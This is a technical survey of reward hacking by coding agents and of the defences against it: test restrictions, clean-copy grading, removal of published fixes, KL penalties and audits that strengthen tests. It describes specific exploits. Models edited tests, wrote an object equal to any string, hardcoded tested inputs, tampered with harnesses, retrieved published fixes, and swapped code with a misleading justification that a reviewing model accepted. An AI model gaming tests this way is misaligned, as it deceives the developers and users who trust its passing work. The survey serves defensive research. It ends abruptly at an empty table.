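A coding agent doesn't choose from a fixed list of edits, so developers mostly restrict which files it can read or change and where it can look for information. The table lists five common restrictions.

| Restriction | What it blocks | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only tests | Editing or deleting tests | The agent cannot correct a faulty test | Code that recognizes the tested inputs |
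| Hidden tests | Reading the expected answers | Less guidance for honest work | Shortcuts that pass without knowledge of the tests |
| No later history | Copying the fix from later commits | Little, if the earlier history stays | Copies of the fix in caches, packages or online |
| No network access | Downloading the fix | Online documentation and new packages | Copies on the machine or in the model's memory |
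| Grading in a clean copy | Altered test scripts and settings | Useful changes outside the repository | Anything in the patch itself |

### Tasks that only cheating can pass

To find out how often agents cheat, researchers usually have to inspect passing solutions one by one. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this with tasks that no honest solution can pass. A language model altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written description. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong, so if `f(2)` should be 4, the test requires 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds the wrong one, so no ordinary function can pass both.

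The instructions tell the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if it finds a faulty test. An agent that passes has therefore broken the rules, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats. The researchers made both versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 shorter programming problems from LiveCodeBench. For the SWE-bench tasks only, they first checked that the altered tests reject both the reference fix and the unchanged program.

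On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. On the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time. These are all older models, so their rates say little about current ones. The ways in which they cheated are more useful here:

- They edited the tests.
- They redefined equality. GPT-5 wrapped an error code in an object that counts as equal to any string, so it matched two different strings at once.
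- They kept a record of earlier calls, so that the same input could give one answer the first time and another the second time.
- They wrote special cases for the tested inputs.

On the conflicting tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time.

An agent that edits a test may still have written correct code. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 fixed the bug and also reversed a line in a test that it recognized as faulty. It disobeyed its instructions but reported the change, and the corrected test matched how Python works. The cheating rates therefore overstate how often agents produced wrong code.

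The case also shows that telling an agent not to edit a file is much weaker than preventing it. Still, stricter wording greatly reduced cheating on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under one of the looser prompts and 1% under the strictest. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The effect was smaller on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where the stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

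### Read-only and hidden tests

Zhong and colleagues also compared three levels of access to the tests on the SWE-bench tasks. By default, agents could read and edit the tests. In the read-only setting, agents could read the tests, but the harness undid any edits before scoring. In the third setting, agents could not see the tests.

Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but it also lowered the agents' pass rate on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that pass rate and stopped agents from editing the tests. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Agents could still cheat by writing special cases or redefining equality.

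The near-zero rate with hidden tests follows partly from the design of the tasks. An agent that cannot see the tests cannot guess that one of them requires 5 instead of 4. The result shows that hiding tests removes this opportunity to cheat, but not that it makes agents less inclined to cheat. According to Zhong and colleagues, most of the few solutions that still passed seem to have been written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests.

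If hiding the tests reduces the number of legitimate solutions, that drop is also hard to interpret. Tests often specify details that a task description leaves open, such as the exact wording of an error message. An agent that cannot read the tests may solve the problem and still fail because it worded the message differently.

Read-only tests help more if a model would otherwise edit them. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents a folder containing a problem, a file for the solution, the tests and the script that runs them. The agents could edit every file in it. The table shows the results for 145 problems with fair tests.

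| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the tests or the script | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Hardcoded answers to tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Used a rule of thumb that does not solve the problem in general | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

Gemini also deleted test files in a few cases, but only after solving the problem, apparently to tidy up. So read-only tests would have prevented only one clear violation, and even then the submitted solution was correct. On nine other problems, whose tests rejected some valid answers, the agents hardcoded answers in 22% to 44% of cases but never changed the tests.

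Gabor and colleagues also withheld up to ten tests per problem. No hardcoded solution to the 145 fair problems passed both the visible and withheld tests, but three of Claude Code's rules of thumb did. An agent can therefore benefit from a test's weaknesses without seeing the test. A typical rule of thumb solves small inputs properly and returns 0 for all large ones, which can pass if 0 is usually the right answer.

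Even a bare pass or fail result can lead to overfitting. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) had a model write a fix for a software issue and a test for it. If the fix failed the test, the model could revise either one, up to 15 times. The researchers then used the project's own tests, which the model never saw, to judge whether the fix was correct.

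| Model | What it saw while revising | Fixes that passed the generated test | Of these, failed the project's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Test and other information | 22 | 14 (64%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Only pass or fail | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| GPT-4o | Test and other information | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| GPT-4o | Only pass or fail | 16 | 11 (69%) |

Hiding the test reduced the number of wrong fixes that passed it, but it also reduced the number of correct ones, from 8 to 6 for Claude and from 9 to 5 for GPT-4o. The numbers are small, but they don't suggest that fixes were more likely to be correct when the model hadn't seen the test.

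A model in training is in a similar position, because each reward depends on whether its code passes the hidden tests. It cannot copy expected answers from those tests, but it can still learn habits that often make its code pass.

Developers can also show the agent some tests and hide others. In Xu and colleagues' training setup, the agent can read and run the repository's existing tests, which helps it avoid breaking anything. The additional tests and the grading scripts stay in the evaluator, where the agent can't reach them.

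### Grading in a clean copy

Undoing edits to the test files protects only those files. An agent might also alter the program that runs the tests, that program's settings or an installed package. To prevent this, the harness can extract the agent's changes as a patch, apply it to a fresh copy of the repository, add the hidden tests and run them there. Nothing else the agent did to its machine then affects the result.

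Testing a fix in a clean copy can discard useful work. If the fix needs a new library and the agent installs it only on its own machine, the fix will fail in the clean copy, which lacks the library. The agent has to declare the library in a project file, and the harness has to install it.

The patch itself can still interfere with grading, because the tests run the patched code. Some of GenProg's PHP patches passed by exiting early. GPT-5's object that equals any string would also work in a clean copy. A harness can prevent both tricks by running the patched program separately, collecting its output as plain text and comparing that text with the right answer. The harness would still accept a program that recognizes the tested input and prints the expected output.

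### Removing the published fix

Many training tasks come from public repositories whose developers have already published the fix. The report on *MiMo-V2.6* describes how agents looked for it:

- For a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool, the agent installed a later release and read its source code.
- For a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, it downloaded the current version of the faulty file.
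- For a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, it copied the whole of the latest repository.
- For a bug in the web framework Django, it read the change history of the original bug report.
- For a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, it looked up which newer versions were available, as a first step towards copying the fix from one of them.

*The Verification Horizon* (on Qwen), *MiMo-V2.6* and Xu and colleagues' CodeLift paper each describe a slightly different way of trying to remove these routes.

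| Project | Repository history | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Removes commits made after the original code change | Off for tasks that do not need it |
| MiMo-V2.6 | Keeps commits up to the base commit | Isolated to restrict access to published fixes and other package versions |
| CodeLift | Replaces the history with a single commit | Off |

Earlier commits can help an honest programmer understand why someone wrote a line of code. MiMo's approach keeps this history. CodeLift's single commit discards it, but that removes the need to check whether an old commit or forgotten branch contains something useful for cheating. Xu and colleagues applied the same safeguards to every method they compared, so their results do not show how much the safeguards reduce performance.

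Turning off the network has a more obvious drawback, since the agent cannot consult documentation or install packages. MiMo's developers therefore leave the machine with the third-party packages needed to rebuild each project. Qwen's developers leave the network on for tasks that require it, but the agent may then be able to find the fix online.

When developers prepare a task, they may build the project with the reference fix applied, which can also leave copies of the fix in compiled files or caches. *MiMo-V2.6* describes removing these files, along with build logs, leftover patches and the output of earlier test runs. Some of the caches are outside the repository, so cleaning only the repository would miss them.

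MiMo's developers then had a separate "hack agent" attack the prepared tasks. They gave it examples of earlier exploits, such as recovering the solution from a cache or a preinstalled copy of the project, and told it to also look for new ones. It found many exploits that the developers had not seen in training and that their cleanup had missed. They blocked these and ran the agent again, repeating the process until it could not find a successful exploit in any of the tasks.

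That doesn't prove none remained, especially since the model in training keeps changing. The developers therefore kept inspecting its attempts, and an automated grader set the reward to zero when it confirmed a hack. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training run, but each training step included about 25,000 attempts, so 2% would be 500 per step. The figure reflects all of the measures together, so it does not show how much the cleanup contributed.

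Measurements by Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, suggest how much access to known fixes can raise a model's score. On one version of SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 91.2% of tasks with the standard harness and 82.0% with a stricter one. The gap was generally smaller for GPT models and large for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5. Cursor concluded that Composer's standard score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of the benchmark, partly reflected access to known fixes. But a stricter harness may also hinder honest work, so cheating may not explain the whole drop.

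### What agents do in a hardened environment

*The Verification Horizon* reports how a Qwen model behaved after its developers had removed later commits and restricted network access. An automated review checked the model's attempts at training tasks for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour, and a single attempt could show several kinds.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
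| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the test harness | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |

Attempts that involved tampering passed less often than average, while those that retrieved an existing solution passed more often. The Qwen team sees this as a sign that hardening has made several known exploits less useful, but that agents can still benefit from looking for an existing solution. It therefore added a monitor that inspects the model's behaviour during training.

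These are only correlations, and they are weak, ranging from −0.11 between tampering with the harness and passing to 0.05 between retrieving a solution and passing. Agents may tamper mainly when they are stuck on a hard task. If they would have passed only 20% of such tasks without tampering, a pass rate of 41.5% would be a large gain, and training would reinforce the tampering. Similarly, solutions may be easiest to find for well-known projects whose bugs the model could often have fixed anyway.

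The researchers would have to compare attempts at the same task with and without tampering to see whether a model gains from it. They would also need figures from an environment without the safeguards to see whether hardening helped.

A below-average pass rate doesn't make a behaviour harmless in training either. Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all attempts that both showed a behaviour and passed. Tampering with the harness occurred in about 5.7% of passing attempts, retrieving a solution in 5.2%, and overfitting to visible tests in about 26%. The tampering may not have caused these passes, but a reward based only on the tests reinforces everything the model did in a passing attempt.

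### Cheating in files the agent is allowed to edit

An agent that fixes bugs needs permission to change the program, and it can use that permission to add code that detects the tests. For example, correcting the comparison in the withdrawal function and adding a special case for the tested balance are both edits to the same file, so file permissions cannot allow one and block the other.

*ImpossibleBench* traces how GPT-4.1 arrived at such a special case. The task was to fix a bug in Sphinx. The model's first submission was correct and failed only because of the impossible test, which called a method named `other_method` and then expected a second method to return a different string. By its fourth submission, GPT-4.1 had written code that checks for the name `other_method` and makes the second method return the string the test expected.

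A reader would probably notice this, but other cases are harder to spot. In one Django task, the agent had to replace the outdated setting `db` with `database`. The altered test required the program to prefer `db` when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 first wrote code that checks for `database` and then `db`, which was correct. After failing the test, it swapped the two names and justified the change as backward compatibility. Another model, Claude Opus 4, reviewed the attempt for cheating and accepted the explanation.

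A rule about the form of the code, like the anti-patterns in program repair, would not help much in such cases. A rule that rejected the reversed order of `database` and `db` would have to specify what this particular program should do, which is the purpose of an oracle.

Similar behaviour can develop in training even when the agent cannot reach the grader. *MiMo-V2.6* describes its developers' audit of models they had trained on test results without an additional grader of code quality. The audit found that these models increasingly hid errors, loosened checks on inputs and added code for situations that might never occur. Such changes raise the chance of passing an unknown test, and an agent can make all of them in files it is allowed to edit.

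Giving the agent another option, rather than taking one away, sometimes helps. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for human attention. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The option lowered performance on the original tasks only slightly.

By contrast, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, and the honest pass rate from 80% to 83%. GPT-5 submitted five honest solutions before writing the object that equals any string. An option to stop would also need a suitable reward in training, because if flagging a faulty task earns nothing and cheating on it earns 1, the rewards favor cheating over flagging.

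### Penalizing distance from the starting model

All of these restrictions work on the model's surroundings. Developers can also limit how far training moves the model from where it started. The usual way is to subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose the starting model chooses behaviour *i* with probability *qᵢ* and the trained model chooses it with probability *pᵢ*. Training then maximizes

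average reward − *β* × (sum over all *i* of *pᵢ* × ln(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*)),

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/*β*) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Like Prophet's ranking, this makes unusual choices less likely without forbidding them.

With the penalty, the ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts in the previous section's hypothetical example starts at 1/19 and ends at

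(1/19) × exp((*s* − *h*)/*β*).

where *s* and *h* are again the pass rates of shortcuts and honest attempts. This is the earlier formula with 1/*β* in place of the number of training steps, so in this example the penalty has the same effect as stopping early. With *s* = 90% and *h* = 30%, shortcuts end up in about 96% of attempts if *β* is 0.1, but only 9% if *β* is 1.

However, the stronger penalty also holds back honest improvement, because it depends on how far the model has moved, not on whether the change is good. Suppose that instead of a shortcut, 5% of the model's attempts use a better honest method that passes 60% of the time. With *β* = 1, training raises that method's share of attempts only to about 7%.

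Some recent training methods omit the penalty. Xu and colleagues set its strength to zero, and the training objective in *MiMo-V2.6* leaves it out. Both methods limit how much a single update can change the model, but many small changes can still add up to a large one. MiMo's results show that developers can keep confirmed hacking below 2% without the penalty, but not whether adding it would have reduced hacking further. Testing that would require two training runs that differ only in the penalty.

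### Training examples of honest conduct

MiMo's developers also tried to make cheating less likely before reinforcement learning began. In early experiments, the model tended to hack its rewards, and the developers turned these cases into training examples. In each example, the model reconsiders the reasoning that led to the hack, revises that step and continues with the task as described. The original mistake remains recognizable, so each example shows both the mistake and its correction. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that this improved the model's alignment but gives no separate measurement of the effect.

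In the hypothetical example, if such training lowered the initial share of shortcuts from 5% to 0.5%, shortcuts would still become the majority because they would earn more reward than honest work, but this would take about nine steps instead of five. The developers could use the delay to find and close the shortcut. The examples could have a lasting effect on their own only if the model stopped trying the shortcut altogether, since training cannot reinforce something the model never does.

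## Strengthening the tests that reward a coding model

A shortcut earns reward only if it passes the tests, so an obvious remedy is to find the tests that wrong patches can pass and improve them. The routine check confirms that the tests fail on the original program and pass on the reference fix. It does not find these weak tests because it doesn't try any of the other patches a model may write in training.

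### Attacking the tests

In the November 2026 version of Rajan's audit, a language model looks for patches that pass the tests without solving the task. It reads the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, then proposes up to three patches. The test harness runs those that the model rates as likely to work.

Since the attacker sometimes just writes the right fix, the audit compares every passing patch with the reference fix:

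1. A script compares the changed lines, ignoring spacing and comments. If they match, the patch is a copy and doesn't count.
2. For the remaining patches, another model writes a short program that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and it notes which of these inputs the issue describes. The audit runs this program with the reference fix and with the attacker's patch.

If the results differ on any input, the task counts as hackable.

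With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 of 127 patches passed, on 14 of the 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For three of the 14, only copies of the reference fix passed. Comparing the patches with the reference fix let the audit exclude those three tasks, which lowered the share of hackable tasks from 28.6% to 22.4%.

Some of the other patches clearly target the tests. One patch for Astropy changes behaviour only while one of two named test functions is running. One for Django sets the security options for a database connection only if the certificate file has the name used in the test, `client.crt`. Other cases are debatable. In another Django task, the reference fix returns an empty result for any empty collection of field names, while the attacker's patch does so only for an empty list. The issue mentions only the list, so the patch arguably solves it. The table's last column gives a stricter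 count, which includes a task only if the results differ on an input that the issue describes.

| Attacker | A patch passes | A passing patch behaves differently | It differs on an input from the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference fix (average of three runs) | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

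The stronger attacker more than doubled the share of hackable tasks although the tests had not changed, so this share depends on both the tests and the attacker. The same attacker also succeeds on different tasks in different runs. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 35 tasks over three runs, but no more than 29 in any one run. A low share may therefore mean only that the attacker was weak or made too few attempts.

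In training, the relevant attacker is the model itself. The last row is the most realistic in one respect, because the model isn't shown any of the reference fix. But the model can attempt the same task many times and learn from each reward.

The sample is also small and narrow. All 49 tasks come from Astropy and Django, two of the benchmark's 12 projects. On R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, only 16 tasks gave a usable result, and 2 to 4 of those were hackable.

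Rajan also checked whether weak tests inflate published scores. Across 134 systems submitted to SWE-bench, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in its first run than on other tasks of similar difficulty. But the gap was nearly as large, 27.1 points, for tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 got any patch to pass, right or wrong. Most of the gap therefore reflects how easy these tasks are to pass, and their weak tests seem to add only a modest amount.

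### Wrong fixes in training data

An attack shows which wrong patches the tests would accept, but not how often a model submits one while trying to solve the task. Rajan's estimate of this, mentioned earlier, is that 6.9% of 873 passing patches in the SWE-agent-LM training data were wrong. Of the 873, 530 behaved differently from the reference fix on some input, and 169 did so on an input that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 and judged 60 wrong (the 6.9%), 91 harmless and 18 unclear. The harmless differences included the order or format of the output.

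The same procedure gave a share of 5.4% (26 of 485 patches) for R2E-Gym. A similar procedure with a stricter review gave 2.3% (9 of 384) for Open-SWE-Traces, a newer collection from Nvidia.

One rewarded patch allowed a login system to issue access tokens over unencrypted connections. Another, from R2E-Gym, set a cookie for every subdomain of a website even when the developer had chosen a setting meant to prevent this. These could be ordinary mistakes, unlike the patch that detects the tests' random seeds. In two of the nine cases from Open-SWE-Traces, the tests checked only unrelated changes that the original developers had made at the same time, so a patch could leave the issue unfixed and still earn the full reward.

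No person checked these verdicts. A second model that did not see the first one's answers called another 32 patches in the SWE-agent-LM data wrong. The reference fix is also an imperfect standard, since in 15 of the harmless cases the model's patch followed the issue more closely.

### Checking new tests from both sides

Once an audit has found a wrong patch that passes, developers need a test that rejects it. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests for 11 tasks. Of the 105 tests that ran and gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference fix. These failures had different causes from those of EvoSuite's tests, which go wrong when they take their expected outputs from a faulty program. Among six similar tests examined more closely, the errors included a wrong import and an expectation that a function would decode special characters when its purpose is to encode them.

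In training, such a test is worse than no new test, because it probably rejects most correct patches and leaves only shortcuts to earn the reward.

A language model also judged whether each new test would block the wrong patch it was written for. Rajan could check 61 of its approvals by running the tests, and only 31 were right. Of the other 30 tests, 14 failed on the reference fix and 16 passed on both the reference fix and the wrong patch. In the run where the judge was the only safeguard, it counted 7 of the 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

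Developers can replace the judge's opinion with a two-sided check, which keeps a new test only if it passes on the reference fix and fails on the wrong patch. Rajan used this check to obtain the tests mentioned earlier for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM data. The 324 are the 60 described above and 264 from a later search through the remaining attempts. The model wrote no test that met both conditions for the other 34.

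The routine check on training tasks has the same form, but its example of a wrong answer is the unpatched program. Rajan's version uses a patch that has already passed the old tests, which is harder to tell from a correct patch.

Even so, a two-sided check covers only two patches. Suppose the reference fix for the withdrawal function also logs a message whenever it refuses a withdrawal. A test that looks for this message passes on the reference fix and fails on the patch that deletes the check, but it also fails on a correct patch that logs no message.

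Rajan found 12 wrong patches among the passing submissions on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, and added tests that reject them. On the eight tasks concerned, the new tests rejected 31 of the 437 patches that had previously passed, including the 12 known cases. Nobody has reviewed the other 19, which may also be wrong or may be correct patches that the new tests should have accepted.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

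Rajan's audit checks for wrong patches that pass the tests. The opposite error is false rejection, where a correct solution fails them. OpenAI tried to remove tasks with this problem when it created SWE-bench Verified. According to *UTBoost* (2025), 93 professional developers checked the original benchmark for unsuitable tests and unclear issues, and OpenAI kept 500 tasks they found sound.

Many of these tasks still had problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, after an audit of 138 of its tasks, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026). Rajan cites the audit's finding that at least 59.4% of these hard tasks reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 are all sound. The share is probably higher among hard tasks than among the rest, since a task that rejects correct solutions will look hard. A later OpenAI audit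 estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken.

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked training tasks for tests that were too loose or too restrictive. They gave a language model the issue, the tests, the reference fix and access to the program. For each task, the model wrote some patches that were plausible but wrong, such as a fix for only the case in the issue, and others that were correct but used a different approach from the reference fix. It then ran the patches through the scorer that computes the training reward. The model labelled the tests too loose if a wrong patch passed and too restrictive if a correct patch failed.

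Of 17,861 tasks that had passed the routine check, 5,351 (30.0%) had tests that were too loose and 3,143 (17.6%) had tests that were too restrictive. One task was to fix a function that inverts an image's colours in Pillow, a Python image library. Its test called the function and ignored the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed. Another task was to add a missing option to a program's help text. A patch that printed the complete text failed because the test also required `usage()` to return the text.

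These counts are approximate because they rely on the model's own account of the patches it ran. The true number of loose tests is probably higher, since the model may have missed some shortcuts.

The balance between the two errors depends on how a dataset was built. In Scale-SWE, one of the three sources, a model writes the issue from the tests. This makes the issue more likely to mention what the tests require, but it doesn't make the tests better at rejecting wrong patches. In that dataset, 18% of tasks had tests that were too restrictive and 36% had tests that were too loose. In SWE-rebench V2, where people wrote the issues, the figures were 23% and 22%.

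If the tests require something reasonable that the issue leaves out, developers can add it to the issue, as Liu and colleagues did for 1,233 tasks. If the tests instead depend on how the reference fix happens to be written, adding that requirement would turn the task into copying a particular solution, so Liu and colleagues discarded such tasks.

### SWE-Bench Pro after 404 hours of repair

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more thorough repair of a benchmark. Language models searched its 731 tasks for problems, and 23 software engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the models' findings. The project repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642.

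| Main defect | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction omits something the tests require | 119 | 22 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The grading setup or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

In one task, a program had to list the applications installed on a Mac. If the program could not read an application's name, the instruction seemed to call for its folder name, `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. None of the systems the researchers first ran solved this task. After they added the missing detail to the instruction, all five systems in a later comparison solved it.

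The engineers corrected the instruction rather than changing the tests to fit it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then wrote a solution from the corrected instruction. The repair counted only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This directly checks for false rejection, but with only one independent solution per task.

Dan and colleagues also began grading each patch in a clean copy. This exposed some agents that could not download a library and had instead built an imitation of it outside their patch.

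Rajan then looked for hacks in 100 of the 642 remaining tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted each task once without seeing the tests and once after reading them. It found a hack for 23 of the 100, and for each of those 23 Rajan obtained a new test that the reference fix passes and the hack fails. One hack replaced a general method for rewriting database queries with a table of the 16 queries in the tests. In another task, a security option was supposed to reject untrusted arguments, but the patch rejected only the two used in the tests. For another 35 tasks, a patch passed the tests, but the audit could not determine whether it was correct.

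The repair may have missed these weaknesses because of how the engineers searched for them. One of the two final audits compared the instruction, tests and reference fix without running anything. The other examined why strong agents had failed, so it could not reveal a wrong patch that had passed. When the engineers did find insufficient tests, they almost always removed the task instead of writing new tests. The project therefore did much more to stop correct patches from being rejected than to stop wrong patches from passing.

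The high scores on the repaired benchmark, up to 99.4% for Claude Opus 5, fit this explanation. They suggest that the tests now rarely reject correct work, but they can't show that every passing patch is correct.

### Whether better tests produce better models

Rajan trained no models, so the audit cannot show how much harm weak tests do in training. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *HARDTESTGEN* by improving the tests for programming-contest problems. They had a language model write programs that generate test inputs, including inputs designed to make particular wrong or slow solutions fail. They then ran up to eight human-written solutions to each problem on these inputs and kept the outputs on which the solutions agreed.

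The new tests reduced both kinds of error. When Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote the programs, 79% of those that passed the new tests were correct, compared with 61% for TACO, an older test collection. The new tests accepted 92% of the correct programs, up from 79% with TACO.

He and colleagues then trained the model Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, once with each set of tests, and evaluated the resulting models on 105 other problems.

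| Model | Solved in a single attempt | Solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with the TACO tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with the new tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

Training with the older tests slightly reduced the model's success in a single attempt. Training with the new tests worked better, but the evidence is weak. On 105 problems, the advantage is eight problems when the model gets ten attempts at each, and the single-attempt improvement over the untrained model is only about one problem. Each set of tests also had just one training run. Since the new tests accept more correct programs and fewer wrong ones, the experiment cannot show which change helped.

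Liu and colleagues asked a model to strengthen the tests for 5,351 tasks from real repositories where the original tests were too loose. They instructed it to check only behaviour that followed from the issue or from the program's established public behaviour, and it succeeded on 4,909 tasks. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 of these, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones.

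After 200 training steps, the model trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of a 483-problem subset of SWE-bench Verified. The model trained with the original tests never exceeded 55.5% in its first 350 steps. The training program stops using a task once all eight of the model's attempts pass. By step 250, it had dropped 41% of the tasks with the original tests and 29% with the stronger ones. With the original, looser tests, it probably dropped some tasks that the model had not really solved, which may be why the model with the stronger tests seemed to learn its training tasks more slowly.

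This is the best evidence that stronger tests improve a coding agent, because the tasks were identical and only the tests changed. The 3.6-point difference is larger than the roughly 2 points by which Liu and colleagues say repeated runs can differ, but most of their comparisons use only one run per setting. All 4,889 tasks had tests that were too loose, compared with 30% of tasks in an ordinary training set, so the benefit there would probably be smaller.

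The strengthened tests had also passed only the routine check on the reference fix and the unpatched program, so the improvement did not depend on proof that every new test rejects a known shortcut. Liu and colleagues later added a check against a wrong patch, but they have run it on just 20 tasks and have not measured its effect on training.

Developers can also discard poor tasks instead of repairing them. *The Verification Horizon* describes a judge model that explores each task's repository and checks whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. When given the reference fix, the judge scored 91% for assessing clarity and 81% for assessing whether the tests match, on a measure that combines precision and recall.

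The Qwen team sorted tasks by how often a model solved them and found a much larger share of poor tasks among those the model never solved. Developers might keep such tasks because they appear difficult. Training on the tasks that remained after filtering improved results on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

Liu and colleagues also tested filtering. A model trained on 7,500 tasks that had passed their audit did better at all five points of comparison than one trained on 7,500 others. However, the audit had rejected almost all of the tasks in the second set. The experiment shows that tasks that pass the audit are better for training than tasks that fail it, but it overstates what a developer would gain by filtering an ordinary mixture.

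### An experiment that found almost no difference

The experiment on short Python problems mentioned earlier had a different result. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 problems from MBPP. The reward came from the original tests (about three per problem) in one version and from a separate set of about 105 generated tests per problem in the other. Zhang repeated each version five times and preregistered the main analysis.

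After 400 steps, the model trained with the larger test sets did only 0.20 percentage points better on new problems, though statistical uncertainty allows for a difference of up to about 0.75 points. Both versions outperformed the untrained model, so the small difference was not simply due to a failure to learn. But the original tests made training look more successful than it was, because they gave an average reward 8.37 points higher.

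About 15% of the programs that the original tests rewarded failed the larger test sets. Zhang examined all of these programs and found that just under half were wrong, while the others had failed for reasons such as faulty generated tests. Roughly 7% of the rewarded programs were therefore wrong, about the same share as Rajan found in the SWE-agent-LM data.

This share did not grow during training. It also stayed level when Zhang trained two other small models for 800 steps. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, and there was no sign that training had taught them to exploit the tests. In the hypothetical example of how a shortcut spreads, the shortcut works on many tasks and passes more often than honest work, but the wrong programs in Zhang's experiments were mostly separate mistakes on particular problems. A correct program earns the same reward as a mistake that passes,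 so training does little to favor the mistake when the model can produce both.

A larger model working on a whole repository has more opportunities to find a reusable shortcut, which could explain why Liu and colleagues found a benefit and Zhang did not. But the experiments also differ in other ways. All of Liu and colleagues' tasks had tests that were too loose, while Zhang's initial check found loose tests for only 77 of the 250 problems. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the size of the model and the share of loose tests on the same set of tasks.

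Zhang's initial check also helps identify which tests to repair, and it takes little compute. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each problem. Among the programs that passed the original tests, Zhang counted how many failed the larger set. The problems with the highest share of these failures were mostly the same ones on which the original tests later rewarded programs that failed the larger set. About half of these rewards came from 18 of the 250 problems. Some of the 18 ranked high because the generated tests were faulty, so a developer would have to check both sets before changing either.

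## Using both responses together

Zhang's check used a model's own programs to find weak tests. The same idea can be used to combine the two responses. Restricting the search limits what it can produce, and the wrong outputs that remain show where the tests need strengthening.

### Finding inputs on which patches disagree

Fix2Fit, a repair tool for C programs, looks for new tests among the patches it has already found. Gao, Mechtaev and Roychoudhury (2019), in *Crash-Avoiding Program Repair*, designed it for defects that crash a program or corrupt its memory. Its search space is narrow. Fix2Fit may change the value that a statement assigns, change an if-condition, or put a new condition around a statement. It works as follows:

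1. Fix2Fit collects the patches in this space that pass the existing tests.
2. It sorts them into groups. Two patches share a group if their new expressions take the same values on every test so far.
3. A fuzzer slightly changes an existing input and runs the program on the result. If the run reaches the patched line, Fix2Fit computes the value of every patch's expression there.
4. Fix2Fit splits any group whose patches disagree on the new input. It discards the patches that let the program crash or misuse memory.
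5. The fuzzer spends more time on variations of inputs that split a group, because similar inputs often split others.

One defect was in the video software FFmpeg. A decoder needed `width + 4` free bytes in a buffer before writing to it, but rejected an image only when fewer than `width + 3` were free. Fix2Fit found 1,807 plausible patches for this defect. The table shows what three of them do on two new inputs.

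| The patched program refuses an image if | Free space is `width + 2` | Free space is `width + 4` |
|---|---|---|
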